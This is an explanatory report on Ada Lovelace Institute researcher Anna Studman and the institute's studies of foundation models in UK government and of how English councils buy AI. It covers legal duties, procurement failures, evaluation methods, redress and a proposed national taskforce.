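# Anna Studman on AI in public services and how government buys it

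## Anna Studman's career and the 2023 review of foundation models

Anna Studman is a researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a UK body that studies how data and artificial intelligence (AI) affect society. She writes about digital health services and about how England's elected local councils, which provide services such as social care and housing, buy AI. Her background is in journalism and research, according to her institute biography. Before joining the institute, she was a senior health researcher and writer at the consumer group Which?, where she worked on its response to the COVID-19 pandemic, led investigations into health inequalities and coordinated its strategy on protecting consumer data. In November 2025 the institute listed her as a Senior Researcher, working mainly on healthcare.

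Most of Studman's published work at the Ada Lovelace Institute is joint. She was lead author of *Access denied?* (2023), a study of how people with experience of poverty get on with digital health services. Andrew Strait, Mai Stafford and Mavis Machirori made substantial contributions, and Kira Allman designed the research. Studman also led the writing of *Buying AI* (2024), an analysis of 16 pieces of guidance, legislation and policy relevant to public purchasing, with input from Hannah Claus, Machirori and Imogen Parker. Its sequel, *Spending wisely* (2024), drew on interviews and a workshop with people who buy, sell and regulate AI for local government. Machirori and Studman are both named on the cover, but Machirori was the lead author, with input from Studman and Parker. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, cites *Spending wisely* in its own guide for buyers,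 *Responsibly buying AI*.

Views she has expressed in her own name are harder to find. A few sentences appear in *Local government needs better support for responsible procurement of AI* (2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute's press release for *Buying AI*. She warned there that systems can damage public trust if their results are discriminatory, harmful "or simply ineffective".

The Nuffield Foundation, an independent charitable trust, established the Ada Lovelace Institute in early 2018 and funds it. The Alan Turing Institute, the Royal Society, the Wellcome Trust and techUK, the technology industry's trade association, were among its founding partners. The institute's *Strategy 2025-28* (2025) gives its mission as "to ensure data and AI work for people and society". The institute also promises to represent people in debates where it thinks power is unequal, so its papers are not neutral surveys.

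Procurement is the process by which a public body chooses, contracts for and pays for goods or services. Machirori and Studman use the word broadly, to include commissioners, data engineers and equality teams as well as the people who draw up contracts. A foundation model, such as one of those behind ChatGPT, is an AI model that developers train on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. Its opposite is narrow AI, which developers train for one task in one setting.

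### The review and its evidence

The Ada Lovelace Institute set out its position on foundation models in a review published in October 2023, *Foundation models in the public sector*. Elliot Jones wrote it, with contributions from Renate Samson, Matt Davies, Lara Groves and Andrew Strait, and neither the credits nor the acknowledgements mention Studman. The institute published a short policy briefing under the same title that month. The briefing names no author and lists only the policy team as a contact, so there is no basis for crediting her with that either.

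Studman's procurement research starts from this review. In the opening pages of *Buying AI*, she and her colleagues cite Jones's review for what public bodies hope to get from AI, and for the principle that decisions about welfare, healthcare and education require more transparency and explanation than most private uses do.

For evidence, Jones reviewed academic literature, news reports and transparency documents on what government was using or about to use. Evidence also came from two roundtables, one with government teams and one with people from industry, civil society and academia. Between 27 June and 19 July 2023, the AI Law Consultancy, commissioned by the institute, searched UK legislation and public bodies' published work for mentions of foundation models and related terms.

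The roundtables are the weakest part of this, for reasons Jones partly acknowledges. Officials might keep to agreed lines, and outside experts might arrive with preconceptions. Companies with an interest in selling to government were also involved, and Jones thanks staff of Faculty, Palantir, Accenture and Amazon Web Services.

The legal search found no UK law on public-sector governance or decision-making that mentioned foundation models. Data protection and equality law still applied to them, but many regulators could not be sure how far their powers reached. Regulators that exceed their powers risk losing in court, so this uncertainty gives them a reason to hesitate.

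Government made very little official use of foundation models in 2023. Participants knew of demos, prototypes and proofs of concept, but none knew of a live system open to large numbers of civil servants or the public. Staff were using the technology unofficially, well ahead of their employers. One local authority leader learned at a staff away day that many employees already used ChatGPT. David Eaves, who studies digital government at University College London, compared this to Dropbox, which staff started using at work without waiting for the IT department. By 29 June 2023 the Central Digital and Data Office had issued guidance that let civil servants use public chatbots with caution, but told them never to enter personal, sensitive or classified information.

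The proposed uses were mostly clerical: summarising reports, sorting casework, answering public enquiries, and finding documents scattered across departments. The briefing calls their benefits "unproven" and "speculative", and Computer Weekly's *Public sector buyers of AI tech must interrogate its suitability* reports this judgment near the top. The article also notes that the government had already launched a £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce that June.

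### Four routes into government

A public body can get a foundation model in four ways, on Jones's account, and the choice largely settles who handles its data.

A public body can build a system in-house by training a model from scratch or by fine-tuning one that others have released openly, which means training it further on data from a particular setting. If the body runs the model on its own servers, no data has to leave the organisation, and Jones suggests that officials could then process documents classified as Official-Sensitive or above. This approach requires skilled staff, whom the public sector struggles to recruit. It also doesn't remove the privacy risk, because models can reproduce details from their training data. A model fine-tuned on one department's files might reveal them to another.

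A supplier can instead tune a model for government and may fit it into existing software, for example as a search tool for internal databases. The supplier is likely to handle government data while doing this, and what it may keep or reuse depends on the contract.

A service can also access a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. The model stays on the provider's computers, so every use sends data to the provider and brings back an answer. If a resident describes their debts to a council chatbot that works this way, the description goes to the company running the model. Jones therefore tells buyers to make sure that sending data does not violate anyone's privacy, for instance because the provider has poor cybersecurity.

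Lastly, staff can use models through consumer tools such as ChatGPT, image generation in PowerPoint and editing suggestions in Google Docs. The public body doesn't have to do any technical work. Control over data depends on what each employee pastes into the tool, which is why the June 2023 guidance concentrated on that.

This last route falls outside the later procurement research. Machirori and Studman limit *Spending wisely* to technology that councils set out to buy for a local need, excluding in-house systems and AI upgrades to existing technology. That is a reasonable way to keep a small study manageable, but a model that arrives in an office package through a routine update may never go through a tender, so nobody gets the chance to question the supplier about it.

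Government participants wanted UK data centres for sensitive material, and the Ada Lovelace Institute briefing recommends that data for these applications stay in the country. This makes it easier to comply with laws on sending data abroad, but does less to reduce dependence on large suppliers, since a UK data centre may still belong to Microsoft, Amazon or Google. Jones thinks government already risks relying too heavily on these three cloud companies, and recommends common technical standards to guard against lock-in, where dependence on one supplier makes switching slow or costly.

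### Does the task need a foundation model?

Before choosing any route, officials should ask whether they need a foundation model at all, which Jones calls considering the counterfactual. They define the problem, look at more mature tools that could deal with it, and ask whether one of them would work better or give better value. They judge the options against the Nolan principles, the UK's seven standards for anyone in public office: selflessness, integrity, objectivity, accountability, openness, honesty and leadership. If the answer is still unclear, a demonstration or a small pilot should help. The briefing gives the example of a chatbot for public enquiries, which a public body ought to compare with a narrow AI system and with a human employee.

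There was some reason to spell all this out, even though it sounds obvious. Industry representatives said that public-sector clients saw foundation models as a "magic" solution and feared missing out. Officials remembered the enthusiasm for blockchain, and also described pilots that failed but still gained enough momentum to become a costly norm.

The test compares tools for a given task but can leave unexamined whether the task is worth doing, so a foundation model might beat every alternative at the wrong task. Participants worried that a focus on efficiency would push departments to speed up existing welfare practices, including punitive ones, when they could use AI to find people who are missing out on benefits. Jones's advice to start from the problem helps if whoever defines the problem is willing to look beyond savings. Jones notes that using AI to find these people is also open to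 challenge, because some may stay away from benefits to avoid a bureaucracy they find hostile.

Academics and think tanks across the political spectrum had also discussed a "sovereign" large language model, or "BritGPT", which the British government would own instead of paying for access to someone else's. Advocates expected it to be safer and better suited to public services, and many of them wanted to build it with private companies. In many proposals, the estimated cost was between £200 million and £1 billion over the next couple of years. Eaves argued for a more modest approach, in which the public sector would be a "fast follower" that adopts established technology. The institute opposed BritGPT because it thought training a rival to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was unlikely to bring significant benefits at proportionate cost. It preferred public support for applications that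 the market neglects.

The institute's position on competition looks right. Jones cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the computing power behind leading models grew about 100 million times between 2012 and 2023. A government that had paid for one GPT-4 would soon have needed to pay for its successor. The argument is weaker on control, because advocates of domestic computing also worried about foreign ownership, price rises and damaged undersea cables. Government could address some of those worries more cheaply by running an openly released model on its own servers, an option Jones lists. It would then depend on somebody continuing to release good models, and Jones leaves open whether the market will go that way or towards a handful of large companies.

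### The proposed audit

Once a public body has settled on a model, Jones wants an independent third party to audit the system before it goes live. The requirement would apply to outside suppliers, including those that only provide an API, and to tools that public bodies make themselves. The design comes from researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, and it has three layers:

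- A governance audit looks at the technology provider: its accountability structures and how it manages quality.
- A model audit tests the foundation model for performance, robustness, information security and truthfulness.
- An application audit takes the finished product, checks that it complies with the law, and then assesses its effects on users, groups and the environment.

Separating the audits makes sense because a housing chatbot could use a sound model from a well-run company and still misstate a council's own rules. Only the application audit would be likely to catch that error. A council also cannot inspect how an American developer trains its models.

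Jones also sees the audit as a way for government to use its buying power. Companies that want government contracts would have to submit to it, and their demand would support a market for auditors. Parliament could draw on the results if it later made audits a legal duty. Ideally the findings would be published alongside a system's entry under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, the UK government's template for publishing what algorithmic tools a public body uses and how.

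The review raises five objections to its own proposal and answers some better than others. Audits could increase costs and extend timelines for companies, but Jones answers that they also reduce accidents and misuse, and so may save companies from larger losses. Audits could also slow adoption. Jones thinks some delay is desirable, and would exempt proofs of concept and limited pilots that have their own risk assessment, a defined scope and a timeline. The audits themselves might be poor, so Jones suggests certification, standard procedures and possibly a board to oversee auditors. That answer depended mostly on future work, since no accepted standards for auditing foundation models existed in 2023. Jones concedes that without standards an auditor may end up as an adviser to the company.

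The other two objections mostly stand. Even a good audit cannot guarantee that it has found every risk, partly because it has to reduce qualities such as truthfulness to a score, and a model can score well without being truthful in the way a claimant needs. An audit also cannot make political choices. Jones imagines a new system for detecting welfare fraud that wrongly flags fewer people but changes which groups those people come from. An auditor can report both effects, but Jones leaves the question of whether the trade-off is acceptable to public deliberation.

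### Government use since 2023

Official use has since gone beyond prototypes. Camille Chichet's *AI in UK Public Services* describes public pilots of GOV.UK Chat, an assistant that answers questions about government services such as tax, benefits and visas. More than 10,000 people asked it 26,000 questions, whereas Jones's participants in 2023 could not point to anything on that scale. Its accuracy rose from 76% in early benchmarks to 90% in later testing.

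The pilots are a fair test of the review's advice, which conflicts on how risky chatbots are. Jones suggests chatbots that retrieve published government documents as a low-risk first use. Elsewhere the review treats a public-facing chatbot as more dangerous than an internal search tool, because bad advice can lead someone to lose a benefit. GOV.UK Chat fits both descriptions. It does not decide who is entitled to anything, and it directs users back to official sources. But as Chichet points out, information affects whether a person applies, delays or gives up.

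At 90% accuracy, roughly one answer in ten is wrong. Whether that is good depends on how often the same people get wrong answers from the ordinary GOV.UK search or a telephone adviser. The exemption for pilots also looks harder to justify, because Jones would require an audit once "significant numbers" of the public regularly use a system, and 10,000 people could plausibly count even if the project is called a pilot.

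Government still uses narrow AI. The Department for Work and Pensions uses a single-purpose model to assess the fraud risk of some applications for Universal Credit advances, which are early payments of the main working-age benefit. The comparison test favours mature alternatives like this one, but they are not necessarily harmless. Officials still make the payment decisions, but the model influences whose application gets a closer check.

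Jones also looked ahead to models that take actions. The examples in 2023 were ChatGPT plugins that could buy food or book travel, and research systems that turned written instructions into screen clicks or robot movements. Jones expected such models to take on many more tasks and to put more distance between people and the actions taken on their behalf. The first expectation has come true, as the leading models in late 2026 work as agents that carry out long tasks using other software. GOV.UK Chat, as Chichet describes it, answers questions but leaves the user to act.

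These pilots therefore don't test the second expectation. Jones wanted a full risk assessment before anyone piloted an action-taking model in a public service, and a clear account of how legal accountability and redress (correction or compensation for someone a system has harmed) would work, "if at all". An assistant that filled in and submitted a benefit claim would need that account on its first day. If it entered the wrong income, the claimant, the department and the supplier could each blame one of the others.

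## How English councils buy AI and where the process fails

A council's best chance to settle who is accountable for an error like that is when it signs the contract. Councils usually buy AI rather than build it, as the Local Government Association (LGA) notes in *Responsibly buying AI*, its 2025 guide for councils in England. The buyer has to comply with four laws, none of them specifically about AI.

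| Law | What the buyer must do | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Procurement Act 2023 | Have regard to value for money, public benefit, transparency and integrity, and publish notices about the purchase | Throughout the purchase |
| Public Services (Social Value) Act 2012 | Consider how a service contract could bring economic, social and environmental benefits, and whether to consult anyone about them | Before the competition starts |
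| Public Sector Equality Duty (Equality Act 2010) | Have due regard to ending discrimination, advancing equality of opportunity and fostering good relations between groups | Before deciding to buy, and for as long as the system is in use |
| Data protection law | Have a lawful basis for using personal data and, where the risk to people is high, carry out an impact assessment | Before anyone processes the data, and again when the processing changes |

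Social value is the economic, social and environmental benefit that a public purchase brings beyond the thing bought. An impact assessment is a structured study of how a system may affect people, carried out before or during its use.

These duties differ in strength. A council that considers consulting residents under the Social Value Act and decides against it has complied. The equality duty is harder to satisfy. The LGA warns that a lack of time or resources doesn't excuse a public body from it, although the effort should be proportionate. A tool for managing traffic, for example, needs less scrutiny than one for identifying people at risk of homelessness. Data protection law can hold up a purchase, because a council that finds a high risk it can't sufficiently reduce must consult the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, before any processing starts.

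The equality duty also stays with the public body when a supplier provides the system. The *Bridges* case, which the Ada Lovelace Institute discusses in *Buying AI*, challenged South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition on crowds. The manufacturer had not given the force access to the data behind the software. The Court of Appeal held that the police had failed to comply with the duty, because they could not rely on the manufacturer's own assessment of whether the system was fair. A council therefore carries the legal risk when a supplier keeps its training data secret.

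### Terms too loose to score

For *Buying AI*, published in September 2024, Studman and her colleagues searched 16 documents for guidance on these duties. They collected more than 50 terms that described good outcomes for the public or ways of checking for them, including 14 for fairness and eight for transparency. They sorted the terms under five themes: inequality and fairness, transparency, public engagement, public benefit and social value, and impact assessments.

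Some of the documents were not meant mainly for councils. The AI white paper sets no obligations for local government. The UK Government's *Guidelines for AI procurement* are for central departments, though other public bodies "may also follow" them.

The guidance extracts in the appendix to *Buying AI* give little help to a council that wants to require that a system be fair. One government guide advises teams to "use only fair and equitable datasets" but gives no test for which datasets qualify. The Data Ethics Framework, from the Central Digital and Data Office, has teams score a project's fairness from 0 to 5. It defines only the two ends of the scale, with 0 meaning a significant risk of harm or discrimination and 5 meaning just and equitable outcomes with negligible harm. Two evaluators could honestly score the same bid 2 and 4, and a losing bidder would have good reason to complain.

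The same appendix has a much better example, in which the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), the equality regulator, describes a police force buying facial recognition. The force requires the supplier to demonstrate the same accuracy for ethnic minorities, women and other protected groups as for white men, which is a test a bidder can pass or fail. The force would still have to specify whether it meant false matches or missed ones, since a system could treat groups equally on one measure and not on the other.

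Buyers can score social value without looking at the technology. The standard local government method gives suppliers credit for school talks, work placements, donations to community projects and the like. The guidance recommends reserving 10% to 20% of the marks for social value. A company selling software that predicts which older residents will fall could earn those marks for its school talks, even if the software was used to watch people too closely at home. Studman and her colleagues would expand the definition of social value to include the effects of the technology. That seems right, although a careful buyer can already score those effects under quality.

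There is probably less confusion than the number of terms suggests. Fairness in data protection law concerns how an organisation handles personal data, while the equality duty concerns groups who share characteristics such as race or disability. Using one word for both would hide that legal difference. Reading the documents also can't show how buyers cope with them in practice, which the second study examined.

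### What buyers and suppliers described

For *Spending wisely*, published in autumn 2024, Machirori and Studman interviewed 29 experts from 19 organisations, including academics and civil servants, and held a workshop with 17 participants. They sorted the problems into five groups: confusing rules, poor data and infrastructure, uncertainty about how AI works, suppliers who know more than buyers, and a market that a few large firms dominate.

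The confusion over terms also affected purchasing. "AI" can mean a chatbot or a risk score, and buyers without technical expertise had to work out for themselves which kind might suit their problem. That makes it hard to write a firm specification, and a buyer without one is more likely to accept whatever the supplier is selling.

A council's incomplete records make an AI system's outputs less reliable, and its old IT may need an expensive upgrade that wasn't included in the original price. Many councils also lack the capacity to record whom a system has affected, so they may not notice harm. Some have given suppliers data to train a model during the purchase without knowing what it was worth to the supplier, which makes it hard to negotiate a good price. They also didn't always realise that they might not get the data back, or might later have to pay for insights drawn from it.

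When buyers ask how a model works, suppliers often cite intellectual property. Machirori and Studman add that buyers often don't know exactly what data to request, and so get a blanket refusal. Councils also know little about each other's results. Interviewees described vendors who took advantage of this by exaggerating how widely their products were used and how well they had worked. A buyer might expose such a claim by phoning another council, but would need to know which one to call.

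Councils therefore rely on suppliers to monitor and evaluate their own products. Part of this problem is internal, as some staff in data governance and digital roles reported that colleagues involved them only after making the decision, or not at all. Involving them earlier would cost much less than hiring new experts.

Buyers have few alternatives in this market. Many purchases go through frameworks, which are lists of approved suppliers. Interviewees said the minimum contract values on central government's frameworks price out smaller firms. Buyers and suppliers both said frameworks offer no obvious assurance about how the companies or their technology have been vetted. The listed firm may also be a reseller, which can make it harder to get answers about the model or to trace who is responsible when something goes wrong.

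With few bidders to choose from, councils can end up with long contracts and unfair clauses that lock them in. Some councils also contribute to lock-in by not planning for a system that disappoints, so they never ask for a way out of the contract. Interviewees from local government thought smaller, local suppliers might provide more social value. That is plausible, but Machirori and Studman don't compare contracts to test it, and a small firm can also lock a council in.

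### An invented purchase

Machirori and Studman divide a purchase into five stages: problem definition, routes to market, tool acquisition, procurement and post-contract. In the invented example that follows, a council called Eastmere wants to cut the time its social workers spend writing up home visits, and is considering software that records the conversation and drafts a case note.

Commissioners, IT staff and people who know the service should all help define the problem. Eastmere's social workers might explain that most of the lost time goes on typing the same details into two systems, which a note-drafting tool wouldn't fix. If the council still wants the tool, it considers social value and starts its equality assessment at this stage. It needs to know, for instance, how well the software works for a resident with a speech impairment. Cabinet Office guidance on the Social Value Act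 treats consultation as less relevant to "back office" services but doesn't define them. A council could therefore class note drafting as back-office work, even though a decision about someone's care may depend on the note.

Eastmere then chooses how to buy. It could run a tender, perhaps jointly with its neighbours, or use the AI Dynamic Purchasing System, an online catalogue that the Government Commercial Agency offers to any public-sector buyer on its *Artificial intelligence solutions* page. According to the agency, a list of eligible suppliers is valid for only two working days, because new ones can join at any time, and excluding an eligible supplier could breach procurement regulations. Accepting an offer from a salesperson with a good demonstration would be much easier. Interviewees for *Spending wisely* reported that some suppliers do ignore the official routes and sell directly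 to councils, which leaves buyers less able to check what they are told.

At the tool acquisition stage, Eastmere can buy an off-the-shelf product, commission a bespoke one or have its own staff build one. It chooses an off-the-shelf product because that is quick. It buys from a reseller, and another company owns the model.

The procurement stage covers the contract, any pilot and the formal assessments. Eastmere asks for error rates for different groups of speakers, but the reseller doesn't have them and the developer refuses to share them. After *Bridges*, Eastmere can't rely on the developer's word alone that the product is fair. It could run a pilot and compare the product's drafts with notes that social workers write themselves, or decide not to buy the product. The LGA calls not going ahead a "legitimate outcome", but a director who has already promised the savings may find that hard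 to accept.

After the contract starts, the council should check whether the tool is solving the original problem. Suppose the developer replaces the model after six months, and the new one tends to leave out what family carers say. Eastmere will find out only if somebody compares the notes with the recordings. By then, thousands of notes may be in the supplier's format, with three years left on the contract. If Eastmere didn't negotiate a break clause and a way to export its data, it will have little leverage over the supplier.

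Eastmere might also get the same tool without buying it, if a supplier adds note-drafting to office software that the council already uses. Social workers could start using it the next morning. In *Buying AI*, Studman and her colleagues call AI that arrives this way "slipstreamed" and give Microsoft's Copilot as an example. Machirori and Studman include slipstreaming in their diagram of the stages, though upgrades are outside the scope of their study.

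The LGA suggests that councils add a contract clause obliging suppliers to flag any upgrade that might involve AI, and then update their impact assessments or carry out new ones. This should help with new contracts, but it will do less for software already in place or where a global company offers every customer the same terms.

### How strong the evidence is

Machirori and Studman call *Spending wisely* "a small piece of research", and it covers only England. They thank 19 participants by name, four of whom are affiliated with councils, in Barnsley, Camden and Manchester. The list may be incomplete, but it includes nobody from a county or district council. Much of the evidence about councils may therefore come from people who work with them or sell to them.

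The study explains how purchases can go wrong, but it didn't count purchases or compare bad ones with good ones, so it can't show how often they do. The first workshop question was about challenges, so the workshops were likely to produce a list of them. Interviewees said that some councils buy AI so as not to be left behind, while a lack of shared knowledge makes councils afraid to try it. Both may well be true in different places, but 29 interviews can't show which is more common.

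The failures documented in *Buying AI* include North Tyneside Council's discontinued system for checking benefit claims, which wrongly rated some low-risk claims as high-risk, and a Hackney Council system for profiling families, which the council dropped because it "did not deliver expected benefits". We can't calculate a failure rate from these cases without knowing how many similar systems worked.

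People in the field mostly recognised the problems described in *Buying AI*. In Local Government Lawyer's *Local authorities being left without adequate support to procure AI*, an LGA spokesperson was "broadly supportive" of the findings and worried about "further market dominance by a handful of global companies". The law firm Capsticks wrote in *Procurement in AI* (2025) that the findings were unlikely to be "news" to people working in local authorities. Albert Sanchez Graells, who studies procurement law at the University of Bristol, goes further in *Learning digital procurement's hard lessons*, arguing that weak guidance compounds a shortage of digital skills and that local authorities are in a "uniquely challenging situation".

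The technology industry's trade body, techUK, agrees that procurement is important. Its *Lessons from the AI procurement frontline* (2026) describes procurement as one of the most consequential control points in AI adoption, and one that most organisations still don't treat that way. Several of these respondents have a stake in procurement, since the LGA lobbies for councils and Capsticks sells procurement advice. Their agreement makes it more likely that the problems are real, but it isn't evidence of how common they are.

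### Guidance since 2024

The most useful addition is *Responsibly buying AI*, which the LGA published in April 2025. It wrote the guide with the EHRC, the ICO and the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI), which works with London's councils. The guide has separate questions for each job, from commissioner to contract owner, and breaks fairness down into specific questions that bidders can answer. Buyers can ask whether accuracy, including false positive and false negative rates, differed between groups, and whether the supplier will test the system on scenarios like the council's own.

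In an invented case in the guide, a supplier reports that 95% of users are satisfied, but the council requires a breakdown by protected characteristic and finds that most of the dissatisfied users are Asian women over 75 in multi-generational households. The LGA also suggests merging the data protection and equality assessments, which addresses part of the complaint in *Buying AI* that buyers face too many kinds of assessment and no clear order of priority. LOTI's *Procurement checklists for building equality and data protection into your AI commissioning* (2026) rearrange the guide's questions to follow the stages of a purchase.

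The guide covers only equality and data protection, so a buyer still has to work out how to weigh these against price and social value. Its view of the market is also optimistic. In another invented case, a council interviews four chatbot vendors, rejects the three that can't answer its questions, and gives the contract to the fourth. A council with only two realistic bidders might have to reject both.

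Central government has changed less. The UK Government's *PPN 017 Improving transparency of AI use in procurement* applies from 24 February 2025, when the Procurement Act took effect, but it does not change policy. The earlier version, *PPN 02/24 (PCR 2015)*, covered central government, and other authorities could choose to apply it. The Crown Commercial Service's *AI Buyers Guidance* links to several more documents, including a generative AI framework for civil servants.

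More help may come from regulators. The EHRC has revised its equality guidance and added case studies for councils commissioning AI, according to UKAuthority's *AI focused update for equality guidance*. In June 2026 the ICO committed to publishing a resource on the data protection checks to make when buying off-the-shelf, cloud-based AI (Lepper, 2026, *Information watchdog to publish guidance for councils on procuring AI*). The resource would be directly relevant to a purchase like Eastmere's.

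Some evidence on whether all this has helped comes from four drop-in sessions on AI ethics in April 2026, a year after the LGA's guide came out, where the local government ministry heard from 60 councils. MHCLG Digital's *From engagement to delivery* (2026) lists their complaints, which are very close to those in *Buying AI*: guidance was fragmented and too high-level for day-to-day decisions, there were no clear minimum expectations, and councils lacked the skills to buy, use and govern AI. The councils chose to attend and the sessions were not only about procurement, but the group is much broader than the one behind *Spending wisely*.

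Councils also told the ministry that ethics is usually reduced to data protection and statutory duties. *Responsibly buying AI* covers roughly those topics, so another guide like it would probably not satisfy councils. The ministry has not announced the national taskforce that Machirori and Studman proposed, but it is funding the LGA to produce an AI playbook for local government and a standard template that combines data protection, equality and other assessments. With the template, Eastmere would not have to work out which forms to fill in, but it would still need the developer's error rates to complete it.

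## Evidence and accountability for AI in public services

Even with the developer's error rates, Eastmere would know only how the product performed in tests that others ran. Studman warned about ineffective systems in the Ada Lovelace Institute press release of October 2024, which also included a call for clearer responsibilities and "enforceable redress". A council therefore has to find out whether the product it buys works, and somebody has to be accountable if it doesn't.

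Studman appears to have said nothing in public since then about the government's drive to adopt AI. In November 2025, her Ada Lovelace Institute biography listed nothing newer than *Spending wisely*. The institute's criticism of the drive has come from her colleagues.

### Finding out whether a system works

Machirori and Studman want councils to hold all suppliers to the same minimum standards, which they call baselines, rather than leave evaluation to the suppliers. Evaluators use "baseline" to mean a record of how things stood before a system arrived. Eastmere needs both a standard, to know how good the notes have to be, and a record of the old notes, to know whether the software has made any difference.

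The UK Government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* covers central government and the delivery of public services. Most of it is ordinary evaluation practice. A council following it decides early on what should improve, for whom and how, and what might get worse. It records the current way of working in enough detail to compare against later. Then it gives the system to some staff and not others, ideally at random, because otherwise the keenest teams may go first and make the software look better than it is.

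This is easier with software than with a new building, because the council can control who has access. Evaluators can randomise who gets the tool, when they get it, or who gets training and encouragement to use it. Randomising the start date would suit Eastmere, which probably couldn't train every team in the same week. Half the teams could start in January and the rest in April. If in February the council also stopped making staff type the same details into two systems, both halves would benefit, so the council wouldn't mistake that improvement for an effect of the tool.

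A council that has already given everyone the software can't do this, but it could compare the change in its notes with the change over the same months in the notes of a similar council without the software. This method is called difference-in-differences.

A single council will often be too small to learn everything it needs to. In three months Eastmere might get a fair estimate of the time saved, but it might see only a handful of residents with speech impairments, too few to tell bad luck from a faulty product. The UK Government wants evaluators to design trials that can detect different effects on different groups. For small groups, several councils will probably need to pool their results.

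Evaluation also has to continue after the roll-out. The government recommends quick checks when a system changes and fuller evaluations at intervals, and tells evaluators to specify which model they tested. If Eastmere's developer replaces the model after six months, the council will have trial results for a version it no longer uses.

Time is one of the easier things to measure, but even an accurate measurement can mislead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a social worker at Eastmere writes six notes a week and each takes an hour. With the software a note takes 15 minutes, so the supplier advertises a saving of 75%, or four and a half hours a week. But checking each draft against the recording takes another 20 minutes, and dealing with the errors missed in checking takes half an hour a week. The real saving is two hours, about 5% of a 37-hour week.

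Residents gain only if those two hours go towards something that helps them. Social workers might spend more time with families, or managers might give them more cases. In *Measuring up*, Parker (2026) reports that some managers in the institute's research on AI transcription implied they might do the latter. Heavier caseloads could still count as higher productivity, though perhaps not for long if the stress made people leave. Parker also describes large differences in how long social workers spent checking transcripts, so other councils may not save the same amount of time.

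Research involving 39 social workers in 17 councils found that assessments of AI transcription tools put efficiency ahead of outcomes for people, according to *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026).

### The public record

Eastmere could use the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard to look up who else uses a product, but there are few records to search. Public bodies had published only 33 by January 2025, according to *Use of AI in Government* (2025), a report by the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who scrutinise public spending. When the National Audit Office surveyed government bodies for its March 2024 report, 70% were piloting or planning AI tools. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since many of those tools may never have got far enough to need a record. The committee still concluded that too few departments were reporting,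 and asked for an update on compliance within six months.

More records would make it harder for suppliers to exaggerate how widely councils use their products. They would do less to show whether the products work, because a record describes a tool and how it is used but doesn't necessarily give results. Participants in the *Spending wisely* workshop wanted a central place to record the effects of particular systems, so that other councils could learn from them. That would be more useful, but it would depend on officials publicising their own bad purchases, and few are likely to volunteer. The institute has since recommended that the government make transparency reporting compulsory, as Eichler reports.

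### Who answers when a system fails

If a council's AI harms a resident, the resident can complain to the council and then to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, whoever made the software. But the resident has to at least suspect that something went wrong, and frontline staff can't always explain a system's output to the person it affects.

The interviewees for *Spending wisely* were worried about a council's own claim against its supplier. Staff in procurement and data governance told Machirori and Studman that councils had little clarity about what to do when a system didn't work as intended. They weren't always sure how to handle a supplier's breach of contract either. Workshop participants wanted to know how the ICO and the EHRC would help councils get compensation.

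A council can sue a supplier for breach of contract like any other customer, so Machirori and Studman overstate the problem when they write that suppliers "hold no accountability" if they don't meet their end of the contract. But the council has to prove the breach, and suing a large company is expensive. If Eastmere's contract covers access to the software but doesn't specify what the notes must contain, a tool that leaves out what family carers say may not breach it. The reseller can also blame the developer, with whom Eastmere has no contract.

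Going to a regulator is awkward too. The ICO and the EHRC enforce legal duties, many of which fall on the council, so a council that reported a discriminatory tool might be reporting itself.

Much of the work on redress therefore has to happen before anyone signs a contract. Machirori and Studman want contracts to set out the criteria for judging a product and how the evaluation will work. If Eastmere's contract set a maximum rate of serious omissions, with a test every quarter, the council would have a measure of success and a way to prove a breach. A large supplier might refuse such a clause from one council, but would find it harder to refuse one that most councils used. Machirori and Studman note that some US public bodies have started to write contract templates with explicit routes to redress.

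### The Horizon comparison

In the same press release as Studman, Parker gave the Post Office's Horizon scandal as an example of the consequences of poor procurement. *Spending wisely* also cites it. Horizon, accounting software supplied by Fujitsu, wrongly showed money missing from Post Office branches. The Post Office trusted the software's figures over the people who ran the branches, and prosecuted hundreds of them.

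Some of this applies to councils' use of AI. The people running the branches couldn't see enough of the system to prove it wrong, much as Eastmere can't inspect its developer's model. The Post Office also told many of them that nobody else was having problems. If councils don't share their results, each may likewise conclude that its problem is a one-off, even though councils have no reason to deceive each other.

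The comparison with Horizon has limits. It was conventional software with bugs, and its figures were either right or wrong. An AI model will make some errors even when it works as designed, so a council has to decide how many it can accept and who will bear them. A case note also has no single correct version to check against. The other example in *Spending wisely*, a Home Office algorithm for streamlining visa applications, is closer to the risk scores that some councils use.

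Much of the harm in the Horizon case came from how the Post Office treated people who said the figures were wrong, and a better tender wouldn't have prevented that by itself. The case is a stronger argument for independent checks and redress after deployment than for the better procurement guidance Parker was calling for.

### The proposed taskforce

Machirori and Studman's main recommendation is a National Taskforce for Procurement of AI in Local Government. It would run for at least three years from when the Procurement Act came into force. Its members would come from central government, the regulators, and the Local Government Association and its networks, and councils could second their own buyers to it. It would research which AI systems councils buy and where, and would begin with four actions.

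They first drafted separate recommendations for particular departments, then changed their minds after testing these on people in central and local government. Many groups were already doing good work on AI procurement, but they were short of resources and struggled to share information in time. Some problems also cross departmental boundaries. A standard clause on error rates, for example, would need lawyers, regulators and buyers to agree on what counts as an error.

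One argument against a single forum is that a taskforce with many members spreads responsibility. If the government instead tells one department to write a contract template by June, everyone can see whether it has done so. Machirori and Studman are also vague about who would own the taskforce, suggesting in one place that existing bodies could and in another that central and local government would share ownership. On redress, the taskforce could only try to influence the government. It would probably have been better to keep the separate recommendations and give the taskforce the job of following them up.

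The government doesn't appear to have replied to the proposal. The closest it has come is GDS Local, a unit that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) launched in November 2025. Dunton (2025) reports in *DSIT launches ‘GDS Local’ unit* that one of its jobs is to reform how councils buy technology, and in particular to end lock-in. The Government Digital Service (GDS) and council staff drew up a shared vision for local government technology in April 2026, according to the UK Government's *Local government* page.

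| Taskforce action | Closest equivalent so far |
| --- | --- |
| Make laws and guidance clear, consistent and practicable | The LGA's 2025 guide, and the playbook that the local government ministry is funding |
| Gather evidence on what councils buy and set measures of success | No clear equivalent, though the institute has proposed a "What Works Centre" for AI in public services |
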